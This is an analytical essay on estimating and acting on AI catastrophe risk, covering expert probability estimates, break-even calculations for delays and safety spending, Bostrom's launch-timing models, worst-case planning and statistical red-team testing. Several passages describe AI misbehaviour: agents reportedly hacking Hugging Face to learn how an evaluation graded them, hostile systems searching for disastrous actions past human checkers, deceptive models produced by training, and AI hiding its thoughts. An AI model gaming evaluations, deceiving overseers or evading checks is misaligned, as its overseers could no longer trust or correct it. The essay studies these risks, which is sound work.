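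Hubinger's figure is not unusual among AI researchers. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Hubinger's estimate covers a narrower outcome and only the next ten years. The survey is good evidence that the worry extends well beyond the companies, but weaker evidence about the risk itself, because the respondents have read many of the same arguments and could share the same mistakes. Some researchers raise the alarm without giving a number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

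Geoffrey Irving (2026) gives a much higher figure in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, published in TIME in October. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. He doesn't claim this figure is precise. He uses it mainly to express his view that several basic debates about AI are unresolved and will stay that way until it is too late to change course.

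A risk estimate near 50% depends on a view about how the answers to several uncertain questions combine to cause catastrophe, as well as on uncertainty about each question. If three independent questions each have an even chance of a bad answer, the risk is 12.5% if catastrophe requires all three bad answers and 87.5% if one is enough.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving thinks an AI system would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning with other AI agents. He notes that companies train AI for very similar abilities. This is a strong reason to think that AI could become capable of killing everyone, but it is weaker evidence about whether AI would want to or whether people would stop it.

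Narayanan and Kapoor did not respond directly to the 10% figure, but in the same month they published a long essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). It discusses a recent case in which hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Many AI safety researchers saw this as a crisis for alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that safety should not depend on alignment alone. According to The News International's summary, they would also monitor and restrict AI systems, use AI to defend against AI attacks, and prepare essential services to recover from attacks that succeed.

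*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that AI will be a very important technology, like electricity or the internet, and rejects the idea that it is close to a separate species. If this view is right, several layers of ordinary protection could keep the risk low even when alignment fails. But if AI systems become much more capable than the people and programs guarding them, one system might defeat several layers at once. The Hugging Face incident is consistent with either view, because the agents got past their restrictions but nobody died.

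In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers tries to work out his own position. He says he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be. He describes the debate as a series of layers, where the first holds the objections that occur to people straight away, the second holds the standard answers to them, and so on. One of his own early objections was that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now thinks that until recently nearly all his arguments against the risk came from the first layer.

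Gowers's approach is a practical way to look for model error. Someone who gives a low probability because of an objection can check whether the objection has a well-known answer, and whether anyone has rebutted that answer. He also reports the case for acting without a settled estimate. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This holds whether the starting risk is 5% or 50%, but it depends on how much the work would reduce the risk, which may be just as hard to estimate.

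### Replacing the single number

Some risk analysts would keep the mathematics but report more than one figure. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, the source of the earlier half-seen die example, Lohn (2026) proposes dividing 100% into three shares: evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. "Belief" is the share for, and "plausibility" is the share for plus ignorance. An analyst can recover a probability by dividing the share for by the sum of the shares for and against.

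Lohn applies this to a study in which a sceptical group put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. The hypothetical shares below would produce those estimates.

| Group | Evidence for (belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

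On these figures, the groups agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there is against it, which a single probability would not show. The 25% would also rest on almost no evidence, since a small change in either of two tiny shares could shift it a lot.

People would find the shares this method requires at least as hard to estimate as a probability, and the rules for combining experts' views can give very different answers. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they assign the remaining shares to ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32%, but if they assign them to certainty that no catastrophe will happen, it is only 3% or 4%, depending on the rule. High plausibility may also mislead, because it can simply reflect a lack of evidence against a claim. A planner who treated 99.85% as the worst plausible probability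 would be preparing for near-certain disaster because nobody knew enough to rule it out.

Jackson and colleagues review methods that build the uncertainty into the risk model. One approach is to report a range instead of a precise probability and to record the assumptions behind it. A range of 0.05% to 1% would not settle the decision about the delay, so decision-makers would need another rule to choose.

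They also compare two main proposals for producing the estimates. Scenario-based estimation traces how a particular hazard could lead to harm, then estimates the likelihood and severity of each path. The alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a conditional probability for each link. For example, if an AI system hides its goals, that could let it pass a safety test and also make it harder to monitor after release. A network can represent both effects as coming from one cause, so the analyst doesn't count the test and the monitoring as independent protections. When a new test result or incident comes in, the analyst can update every probability that depends on it. But a large network needs many conditional probabilities, which experts struggle to supply accurately.

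These methods can only cover dangers that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a regular process for finding more. One team writes detailed stories of possible AI disasters, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the process begins again. The aim is a distribution that gives the probability of losses of every size.

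American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. The government asks them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and specifies the amount of explosive and the wind speed. Nothing like it has happened there, but these details let an insurer work out which buildings and workers would be affected.

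Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently, so that the people who invent a disaster don't also decide how likely it is. They expect detailed stories to restrain pessimism as well as complacency, because an underwriter can see each thing that would have to happen. Detail can also make an unlikely story more convincing, so this benefit depends on the underwriters estimating the likelihood of each step well.

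Underwriting is better suited to estimating the risk of large disasters than the risk of extinction. Underwriters have experience with cyberattacks, power failures and epidemics, and could use it to estimate the chance that AI does a trillion dollars of damage. They have no such experience for estimating the chance that a disaster of that size goes on to kill everyone, and no insurer has ever needed to price that risk.

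## Weighing what caution saves against what it costs

In expectation, a precaution is worth taking when it saves more than it costs. The break-even probability is the probability of catastrophe at which the two are equal. Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would kill L people. A precaution that removes a share r of that probability saves p × r × L lives in expectation. If it costs C lives, the two sides are equal when

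p = C ÷ (r × L).

In the one-year delay example, C is 1 million, r is one tenth and L is 8 billion, so the break-even probability is 1 million ÷ 800 million, or 0.125%. The delay saves lives in expectation if the risk is above that figure and loses them if it is below. An assessor only needs to judge whether the risk is above or below 0.125%, which doesn't require a precise estimate.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected lives that delay saves | Net effect of delay |
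|---|---|---|
| 0.00002% (Thorstad) | 160 | About 1 million lives lost |
| 0.05% (best estimate in the example) | 400,000 | 600,000 lives lost |
| 0.125% (break-even) | 1 million | None |
| 0.4% (Garfinkel) | 3.2 million | 2.2 million lives saved |
| 1% (worst plausible estimate in the example) | 8 million | 7 million lives saved |
| 5% (Carlsmith) | 40 million | 39 million lives saved |

Ten of the twelve reviewers who published estimates for Carlsmith's argument gave a figure above 0.125%. At any of those ten estimates, expected-value reasoning already favours the delay, so planning for a worse case would not change the decision. The two ways of reasoning lead to different decisions only when the break-even probability lies between the best estimate and the worst plausible one, as it does in the example. They lead to the same decision over much of the range of published estimates.

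That conclusion assumes the catastrophe would kill everyone. Carlsmith and his reviewers were estimating the probability of a permanent loss of human power, which many people might survive. If the catastrophe killed only half of humanity, and the assessor counted only deaths, the break-even probability would double to 0.25%, which is still below Garfinkel's 0.4%.

### How much risk a delay removes

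The answer depends on the one-tenth reduction in risk as much as on the probability of catastrophe.

| Share of the risk that delay removes | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.014% |
| 10% | 0.125% |
| 5% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 1.25% |

If the delay removed only 1% of the risk, even someone planning for the worst plausible estimate would reject it, because it would save 800,000 lives in expectation and lose a million.

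Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI laboratory that divides its computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable, and researching safety. The benefit of a delay depends on how productive the safety research is. Nobody has measured this, so Gan uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's worked example, the risk of losing control of AI is 75% if development runs at full speed for 18 months. If safety research is as productive as those judgements imply, a laboratory that did only safety research would halve the danger from a given model every 2.9 months.

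In Gan's main policy, the laboratory works only on safety at first and then follows its original development path, up to a year late. Because its computing power quadruples in a year, after a year's delay it can keep to the original pace with an eighth of that power instead of half, and put more into safety. Even if safety research is only as productive as the policy requires, the risk falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

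A delay that removed 90% of the risk would be worthwhile even at the example's best estimate of 0.05%. Gan's result shows what a well-used delay could achieve if safety research is productive, but because it rests on forecasters' judgements, it is weak evidence that a real delay would achieve as much. A pause that only stopped development would reduce the risk less, because models already in use would keep adding to it every month and a laboratory that spent the pause serving customers would learn nothing new about safety.

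### Precautions that raise the risk

A delay could also make catastrophe more likely. Suppose it raised the probability by one-twentieth, from 1% to 1.05%. That would mean 4 million more deaths in expectation, on top of the million caused by later medical advances. There would be no break-even probability, because the delay does more harm the higher the starting risk. Someone who plans for the worst case would therefore have the stronger reason to reject the delay.

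The usual explanation of how this might happen is that careful developers would stop and careless ones would not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, while responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic gives this argument as its reason for dropping its earlier promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. The company has an interest in believing the argument because it profits from continuing to develop AI, and it says that the situation has not yet arisen. The argument is much weaker against a delay that binds every developer, like the one in the example.

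A precaution can also make a risk harder to see. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes another justification for Anthropic's policy change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it.

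*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes most of the prize but everyone shares the losses from a catastrophe. Developers in the model may deploy a system even when its expected value is negative, and a higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which they deploy too early. The paper recommends changing the incentives, for instance by making developers set aside money against a catastrophe and share the winnings. If the model is right, warnings alone will not slow a race, and a developer that pauses by itself may only hand the prize to a competitor.

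Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could backfire:

- It could come too early, seem pointless, and leave people unwilling to pause again when it would help.
- An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military programmes.
- Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends.
- Governments could build a system of control to enforce the pause and then keep it.
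- A temporary pause could become permanent.

He gives no probabilities for these, but an assessor can include them in the share of risk removed. Suppose the delay has a 70% chance of working and removing a tenth of the risk, and a 30% chance of backfiring and adding a fifth. On average it removes 7% − 6%, or 1%, of the risk, and the break-even probability rises from 0.125% to 1.25%. A moderate chance of backfiring is therefore enough to reverse the decision at the worst plausible estimate.

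### Bostrom's risky operation

The delay example counts a million deaths as the harm from waiting. In his paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom puts the harm much higher because he supposes that superintelligence could cure nearly all diseases and reverse ageing. This is why he prefers to compare developing it to heart surgery, while other writers compare it to Russian roulette. A patient who refuses the surgery still has a fatal disease, whereas someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe.

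He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, they could expect to live about another 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching then raises life expectancy if

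(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. At exactly 97%, a person has a 3% chance of 1,400 years, worth 42 years on average, against 40 without superintelligence. The limit depends on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, it would fall to 33%.

Bostrom's next model adds the option of delay, just as a patient can postpone an operation. In this model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, and Bostrom calculates the launch date that gives people now alive the most expected years of life. The table shows the best delay for some of his cases.

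| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the risk in the model starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it to 18%, which saves 2% of people in expectation. But about 2.5% of people die of other causes during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting also loses about 2%. The gain and the loss nearly balance, so the best wait is short. If the risk starts at 5%, waiting a year saves only 0.5% of people and loses more than 2%, so launching at once is best in the model.

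The delay example also has a 10% reduction in risk, but in it waiting is better at any risk above 0.125%. It differs from Bostrom's model mostly in how many deaths it attributes to the delay. A death rate of 2.5% means about 200 million deaths in the first year, and Bostrom's model treats nearly all of them as deaths that an immediate, successful launch would have prevented, while the example assumes that such a launch would have prevented 1 million.

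Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% is too high for judging a short wait. He gets it by dividing 1 by the 40 years that people have left, which spreads deaths evenly over time. Most people alive today are unlikely to die soon, and his own count of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.8% of people a year. At that rate, and with risk falling 10% a year, some wait is worthwhile at any starting risk above about 6%, rather than the roughly 19% that his rate gives. The threshold would fall further if new treatments took years to test, manufacture and distribute. Bostrom accepts that clinical trials and distribution would slow the benefits of systems just short of superintelligence.

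The model's longer waits are sensitive to its assumptions about what people value. With a 50% starting risk and a 1% yearly reduction, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before, the best wait becomes 29 years. It returns to zero if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, and rises to 4.4 years if extra years matter less to someone who already has many. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on particular numbers.

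### Why a late pause may be best

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Before a system exists, researchers can only study weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly, see how it fails, and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore assumes very rapid progress for the first weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that as the easier problems run out. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to build the system and then wait a few months or years before deploying it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

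In some versions, speeding up early development is worthwhile because it brings the productive period sooner. In another, the developer runs safety tests during the pause, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it fails. This plan is better than setting the launch date in advance, provided the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

The case for pausing late depends on the burst of progress and on the system being reasonably safe to study. Bostrom assumes the burst but does not demonstrate it. A system that could escape or deceive its testers might cause a catastrophe during the pause, and Gan points out that a late pause cannot undo dangers that came before it. Competition also limits how long a pause could last. Bostrom says any lead the front-runner has is only a few months, so a developer acting alone could not pause for long without losing it.

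### Objections to Bostrom's sums

A reader of Bostrom's paper noticed a footnote in which the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. The paper's first calculation therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain deaths monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer them to the gamble, because the survivors could have descendants. The reader argues that the gamble must therefore be unacceptable too.

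Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only that life expectancy would rise under its assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that the deal leaves some people vastly better off than others. These are good reasons to dislike the deal, but they don't explain why extinction would be better. The reader also argued that the objection applies to the later models, at whatever risk remains on their recommended launch date. The example shows that average life expectancy is not enough to judge a gamble with everyone's life, although the objection weakens as the remaining risk shrinks.

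Bostrom's models also leave out people who are not yet born. Another reader tested how much this matters by supposing that people now alive would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the recommended wait before launch grows from 8 months to 11 years. The longer wait lowers life expectancy from about 1,120 years to 1,008, but it also cuts the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. A modest concern for future people is enough to change the recommendation from hurrying to waiting, without deciding exactly how much the far future is worth.

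Häggström finds the omission striking because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to draw attention to future generations. He also objects that the models count people's well-being but mostly ignore what they want. He expects most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. And he thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, an issue Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss.

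Jan Kulveit raised a similar objection in a comment. He wrote that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that the paper treats them like patients whose wishes do not affect the decision to operate. Bostrom answered that the patient still decides, and that an analysis of the risks can inform the choice. He thinks that concern for children, which favours waiting, may roughly cancel concern for ageing parents, which favours hurrying. The wish for humanity to continue would need a separate analysis. His reply does not answer Häggström's demand for consent, because the public has no equivalent of a patient's right to refuse, and a few companies or governments could make the decision for everyone.

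Bostrom states several of these limits himself. He says that counting only people now alive may be part of a sound moral view, but he would not argue that it is the correct view overall. He also sets aside stranger possibilities, such as our living in a simulation, and says that the paper does not by itself support any particular policy. He accepts that progress in anti-ageing medicine without superintelligence would justify longer waits. Häggström calls the disclaimers a form of deniability, since the paper still makes a vivid case for haste that policymakers may take literally. His worry about the paper's influence is reasonable, but it doesn't make the calculations wrong for the question they address.

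### How much to spend on safety

As a precaution, a government could pay for more safety research instead of delaying AI development. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, evaluates this option using the method that American agencies use for safety rules. These agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than America's annual GDP per person.

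The break-even formula also applies to money. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years would cost each American about $8,600. If a life is valued at $10 million, that spending breaks even when it lowers everyone's risk of death by about 0.086 percentage points. Cutting a 1% risk by a tenth, or 0.1 percentage points, would therefore be just enough.

Jones's full model has four main assumptions in its central case:

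- AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and the danger comes in ten years.
- Spending could remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- The lives of future generations count for nothing.

The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Counting one future generation the size of today's population raises the best level of spending to 29.5%. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

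Halving the model's starting risk to 0.5% lowers the best level of spending to 8.3% of GDP. At 0.1% the best level is zero, because the first dollar would do more good elsewhere. The two assessors in the delay example would therefore disagree about spending too, since the one who relies on 0.05% would spend nothing and the one who plans for 1% would spend almost a sixth of GDP.

Jones is uncertain about most of these numbers, so he also ran the model 10 million times, drawing the risk from between 0% and 2% and varying how well spending works. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% (more than $310 billion a year for the United States) in 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33%, mostly when the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. Jones told Stanford's business school that he could not give the exact right amount but that it was "way bigger than anything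 we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026).

The average of 8.1% is not a recommended budget, because each run finds the best spending for a government that already knows the risk and how well money works. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing either. The effectiveness of spending is also a guess, since nobody knows how much safety a year's GDP would buy or whether there are enough skilled researchers to use the money. The result is stronger evidence that substantial spending could be worthwhile at a 1% risk than that any exact share of GDP is right.

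Jones's conclusion is compatible with moving fairly quickly. His earlier work found that large risks can be worth taking if AI greatly reduces mortality, much as Bostrom argues. Effective spending would also make the risk fall faster during a wait. In Bostrom's model, with a 50% starting risk, raising the yearly reduction in risk from 10% to 50% shortens the best wait from 9.4 years to 3.9 and lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to about 3%.

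## Cases in which expected value itself favours planning for the worst

Planning for an unlikely bad case can have a higher expected value than planning for the likely case. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris lists six reasons for worst-case planning and warns that people often confuse them, as he did with two of them until just before he wrote the essay.

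Mary Phuong distinguishes between expecting things to go badly and concentrating on the cases where they do, which helps to sort these reasons. An adversary, mostly bad options and habitual overoptimism are reasons to raise the estimated probability of a bad outcome. Wanting a general solution and looking for where effort does the most good are reasons to work on bad cases, however unlikely they are. A long list of small failures gives some reason to do both.

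### An adversary that searches for failures

Suppose an AI system can choose among many actions, and one in a million would be disastrous. If it picks 1,000 at random, the chance of a disaster is about 0.1%. But if the system is trying to cause a disaster and can recognise which actions would cause one, it will choose one of them, however rare they are.

Any strong search has this effect, as Garrabrant (2018) shows in *Optimization Amplifies*. Take a million random numbers from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Any one of them has about a 0.003% chance of being above 4, but the largest is almost certain to be. (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, which is the chance of being more than 4 away from the mean in either direction.)

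A strong search also magnifies small errors in its target. Among a million numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the one furthest from 0.499 will almost certainly be near 1, while the one furthest from 0.501 will be near 0. With only ten numbers, the same one would usually be furthest from both. A slightly wrong goal may therefore matter little in a weak system but a great deal in a strong one.

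Developers may not know whether a system is hostile. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is hostile and able to find the disastrous action, and a 90% chance that it picks 1,000 actions at random. The total risk of disaster is about 10%, and nearly all of it comes from the hostile case. Expected-value reasoning then favours safeguards designed for a hostile system, even though the system is probably harmless.

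Expected value favours planning for the worst when something is selecting for the failure and could find it. Shlegeris imagines ten clever people checking a hostile system's proposed actions for hidden dangers, and expects the system to think of something they miss. Partial protection helps little against such a system. If there are 100 ways past a safeguard and developers block 90, the system can use one of the other ten, unless those are much harder to find.

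### Options that are mostly bad

Developers train a model through many small adjustments that improve its score. If most of the models this process can reach are dangerous, it will probably produce a dangerous one, even though it isn't designed to. As an example, Shlegeris cites an argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that training has more paths to a deceptive model than to a reliably aligned one.

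Here the risk depends on how likely training is to produce a dangerous model. If that chance is one in a million, so is the risk. The possibility of dangerous models is not enough, because a model that nobody trains can't harm anyone. Shlegeris's own mistake came from confusing this case with the case of the adversary.

This difference affects which precautions are useful. Halving the chance that training produces a dangerous model halves the risk, but halving a hostile system's options may achieve nothing. Both situations can arise in the same project, since a training process with no aims can produce a model that works against its developers. Counting the possible models is also only a first step, for the reason Thorstad's Dreamland example showed.

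Overoptimism is another reason to expect worse results than planned. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who discussed the essay with Shlegeris, pointed to the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take and how much they will cost. A team can use its past results to correct for this. If its last ten projects took twice as long as planned, it should double its next estimate, but it has no reason to assume the project will never finish.

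### Solving the hardest version of a problem

Cryptographers design systems on the assumption that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though they don't believe this is usually true. A method that keeps messages private from a constant eavesdropper also works when someone listens occasionally or not at all, so they don't need to estimate how often people listen. If no such method exists, they learn that they must protect the messages in some other way.

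AI researchers sometimes plan for conditions worse than they expect. Shlegeris describes work on a training method that assumes researchers have no tools for understanding a model's internal workings. The researchers expect to have some, but want an alternative in case the tools fail. Others look for alignment methods that would be practical even if governments and companies did not cooperate, though they don't think cooperation is hopeless.

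This reason applies if a solution to the hard case also works in easier cases without major drawbacks. Encryption usually meets this condition because it requires few resources and does little harm when nobody is listening. An AI system that refuses every request would be safe even under very pessimistic assumptions, but it would be useless whether or not those assumptions held. If assumptions are so pessimistic that no solution exists, researchers do better to relax them.

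### Working where effort counts most

Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) is a dialogue about a company planning to build drones that trade goods. An investor asks a security expert to advise the company's careless founder, hoping to raise the chance of a secure product from 0 to 10%. The expert replies that effort tends to multiply the odds of success instead of adding percentage points. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, which raises the chance of success from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a 15% chance to about 47%.

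If effort works this way, the chance of success follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that is flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. At a chance of p, the slope is p × (1 − p). This is 0.25 at even odds and 0.0099 at either 1% or 99%, so a small effort raises the chance of success about 25 times as much at even odds as at either of those extremes. The table shows the effect of improving the odds of survival by a tenth.

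| Chance of survival before | Chance of survival after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.10% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 10.89% | 0.89 |
| 50% | 52.38% | 2.38 |
| 90% | 90.83% | 0.83 |
| 99% | 99.09% | 0.09 |

People who think the risk of catastrophe is low may therefore do the most good by preparing for a more dangerous world than they expect, and people who think it is high by preparing for a safer one. In 2021, Shlegeris wrote that many prominent alignment researchers put the risk well below 50% and often studied surprisingly bad scenarios for roughly this reason.

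The better target also depends on how likely each world is. Suppose an assessor assigns a 90% chance to a world where alignment is easy and the risk of catastrophe is 1%, and a 10% chance to one where alignment is hard and the risk is 50%. Work that multiplies the odds of survival by 1.1 raises the overall probability of survival by 0.08 percentage points if it helps only in the easy world, and by 0.24 points if it helps only in the hard one. The hard world remains the better target as long as its probability is above about 3.6%.

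Nobody has measured whether work on AI safety follows a logistic curve. The even-odds cases may also be more crowded or harder to improve than others. An assessor should estimate how much the work would change the outcome in each world, and use the curve only as a first guess.

### Many small failures

Some plans succeed only if none of a long list of unlikely problems occurs. Shlegeris gives the example of a terrorist who joins the people labelling an AI system's training data and corrupts the data. He doesn't think this is very likely, but he can imagine perhaps 100 other scenarios that are about as plausible. If each has a 0.1% chance and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 9.5%.

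Blocking half of the possible failures would cut the total chance of failure to 4.9%, so partial protection is valuable here. If any of the failures would cost $1 billion, preventing one with a 0.1% chance is worth at most about $1 million.

This reason applies if the listed failures are real possibilities, the individual estimates are sound, and the failures don't all have the same cause. If one weakness caused all 100 failures and they always happened together, the total risk would be only 0.1%, and a single repair might remove it. Slightly inflated estimates can also make the total far too high.

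### Deciding what to investigate

A large possible loss can justify investigating a risk long before it justifies a costly precaution. The philosopher Huw Price sums this up in the title slogan of *Big Bang, Low Bar*, which means that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

Planning for the worst can have the higher expected value when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. Hospital emergency departments send many healthy people for heart tests because missing a heart attack could be fatal. Criminal courts do the reverse, letting some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. In both cases, the burden of proof depends on which mistake would do more harm.

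Price's example of a failure to investigate properly is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that made the booster rockets had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. They argued for hours against launching, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers at the agency put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

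Under the break-even formula, even a very small risk can justify an investigation. Suppose a study of AI risk costs $100 million and would let people remove a tenth of the risk at no further cost. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, the study breaks even at a risk of about 1 in 80 million. The one-year delay removes the same share of the risk but leads to a million deaths, so it breaks even only at 1 in 800. An assessor who puts the risk between these two figures can consistently demand the study and reject the delay.

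Price criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed warnings of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. He argues that the journal couldn't have had the expertise to dismiss the warnings as confidently as such a large risk requires. This is a good argument for taking the warnings seriously, but it doesn't show that they are right. It is also compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to restrict AI development, because the warnings can be studied without restricting anyone.

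Price goes further and suggests that the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one per 10 million flights, could serve as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. Such a limit must also account for what people lose by avoiding the risk. In the delay example, expected-value reasoning accepts a risk 5,000 times that limit because a delay that removed a tenth of the risk would lead to too many deaths.

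### Testing for rare failures

An average score can hide the failures that matter most. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* argues that when a system passes 99.9% of its tests, the failures in the other 0.1% are more informative than the score. In its pilot review of ten alignment papers, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample was small and only one person assessed it, so these results are only a rough indication of what the field does.

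*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small language models on 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using the most likely words, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 varied answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A request counts towards the 74% even if only one of its 10,000 answers was harmful. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a harmful answer has a 63% chance of giving at least one in 10,000 attempts.

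Rare failures matter when millions of people use a model. If it answers a million requests a day and one answer in a million is harmful, it will produce one harmful answer a day on average. Whether that justifies worst-case planning depends on how severe the harm is, since a rude answer is only a nuisance but a single usable plan for a biological weapon could lead to a catastrophe.

Collecting 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. For example, if the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give a particular answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as one-thousandth. The method matched the estimates from the full set of answers with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many samples. It lets testers measure the probability of rare failures,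 which expected-value reasoning needs, instead of guessing it.

A test without failures is also evidence, but the strength of that evidence depends on how rare the feared failure is. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 520 prompts with no harmful answers are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 174, at 95% confidence. The table shows how many clean results a tester needs to shift the odds from a given failure rate towards half that rate.

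| Failure rate | Clean results that halve the odds | Clean results that cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 921,028 |

Expected value determines how much evidence of safety a developer needs before releasing a model. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds that the model is unsafe start out even. Developers should release it only after the evidence has cut those odds a hundredfold. If the unsafe release were a million times as bad as the delay, they would need to cut the odds a millionfold. A developer who maximizes expected value will therefore demand very strong evidence against a catastrophic failure, without any special rule for worst cases.

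For rare failures, ordinary tests can't provide that evidence. If testers can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds that the model has a given failure rate below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur finds that a skilled search for failures can do much better. Suppose a team of attackers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. One failed attack then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Ordinary testing would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same for a failure rate of 0.1%. But if the team breaks safe models just as often as unsafe ones, a failed attack is no evidence of whether the model is safe.

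### When a worst-case limit is out of reach or says little

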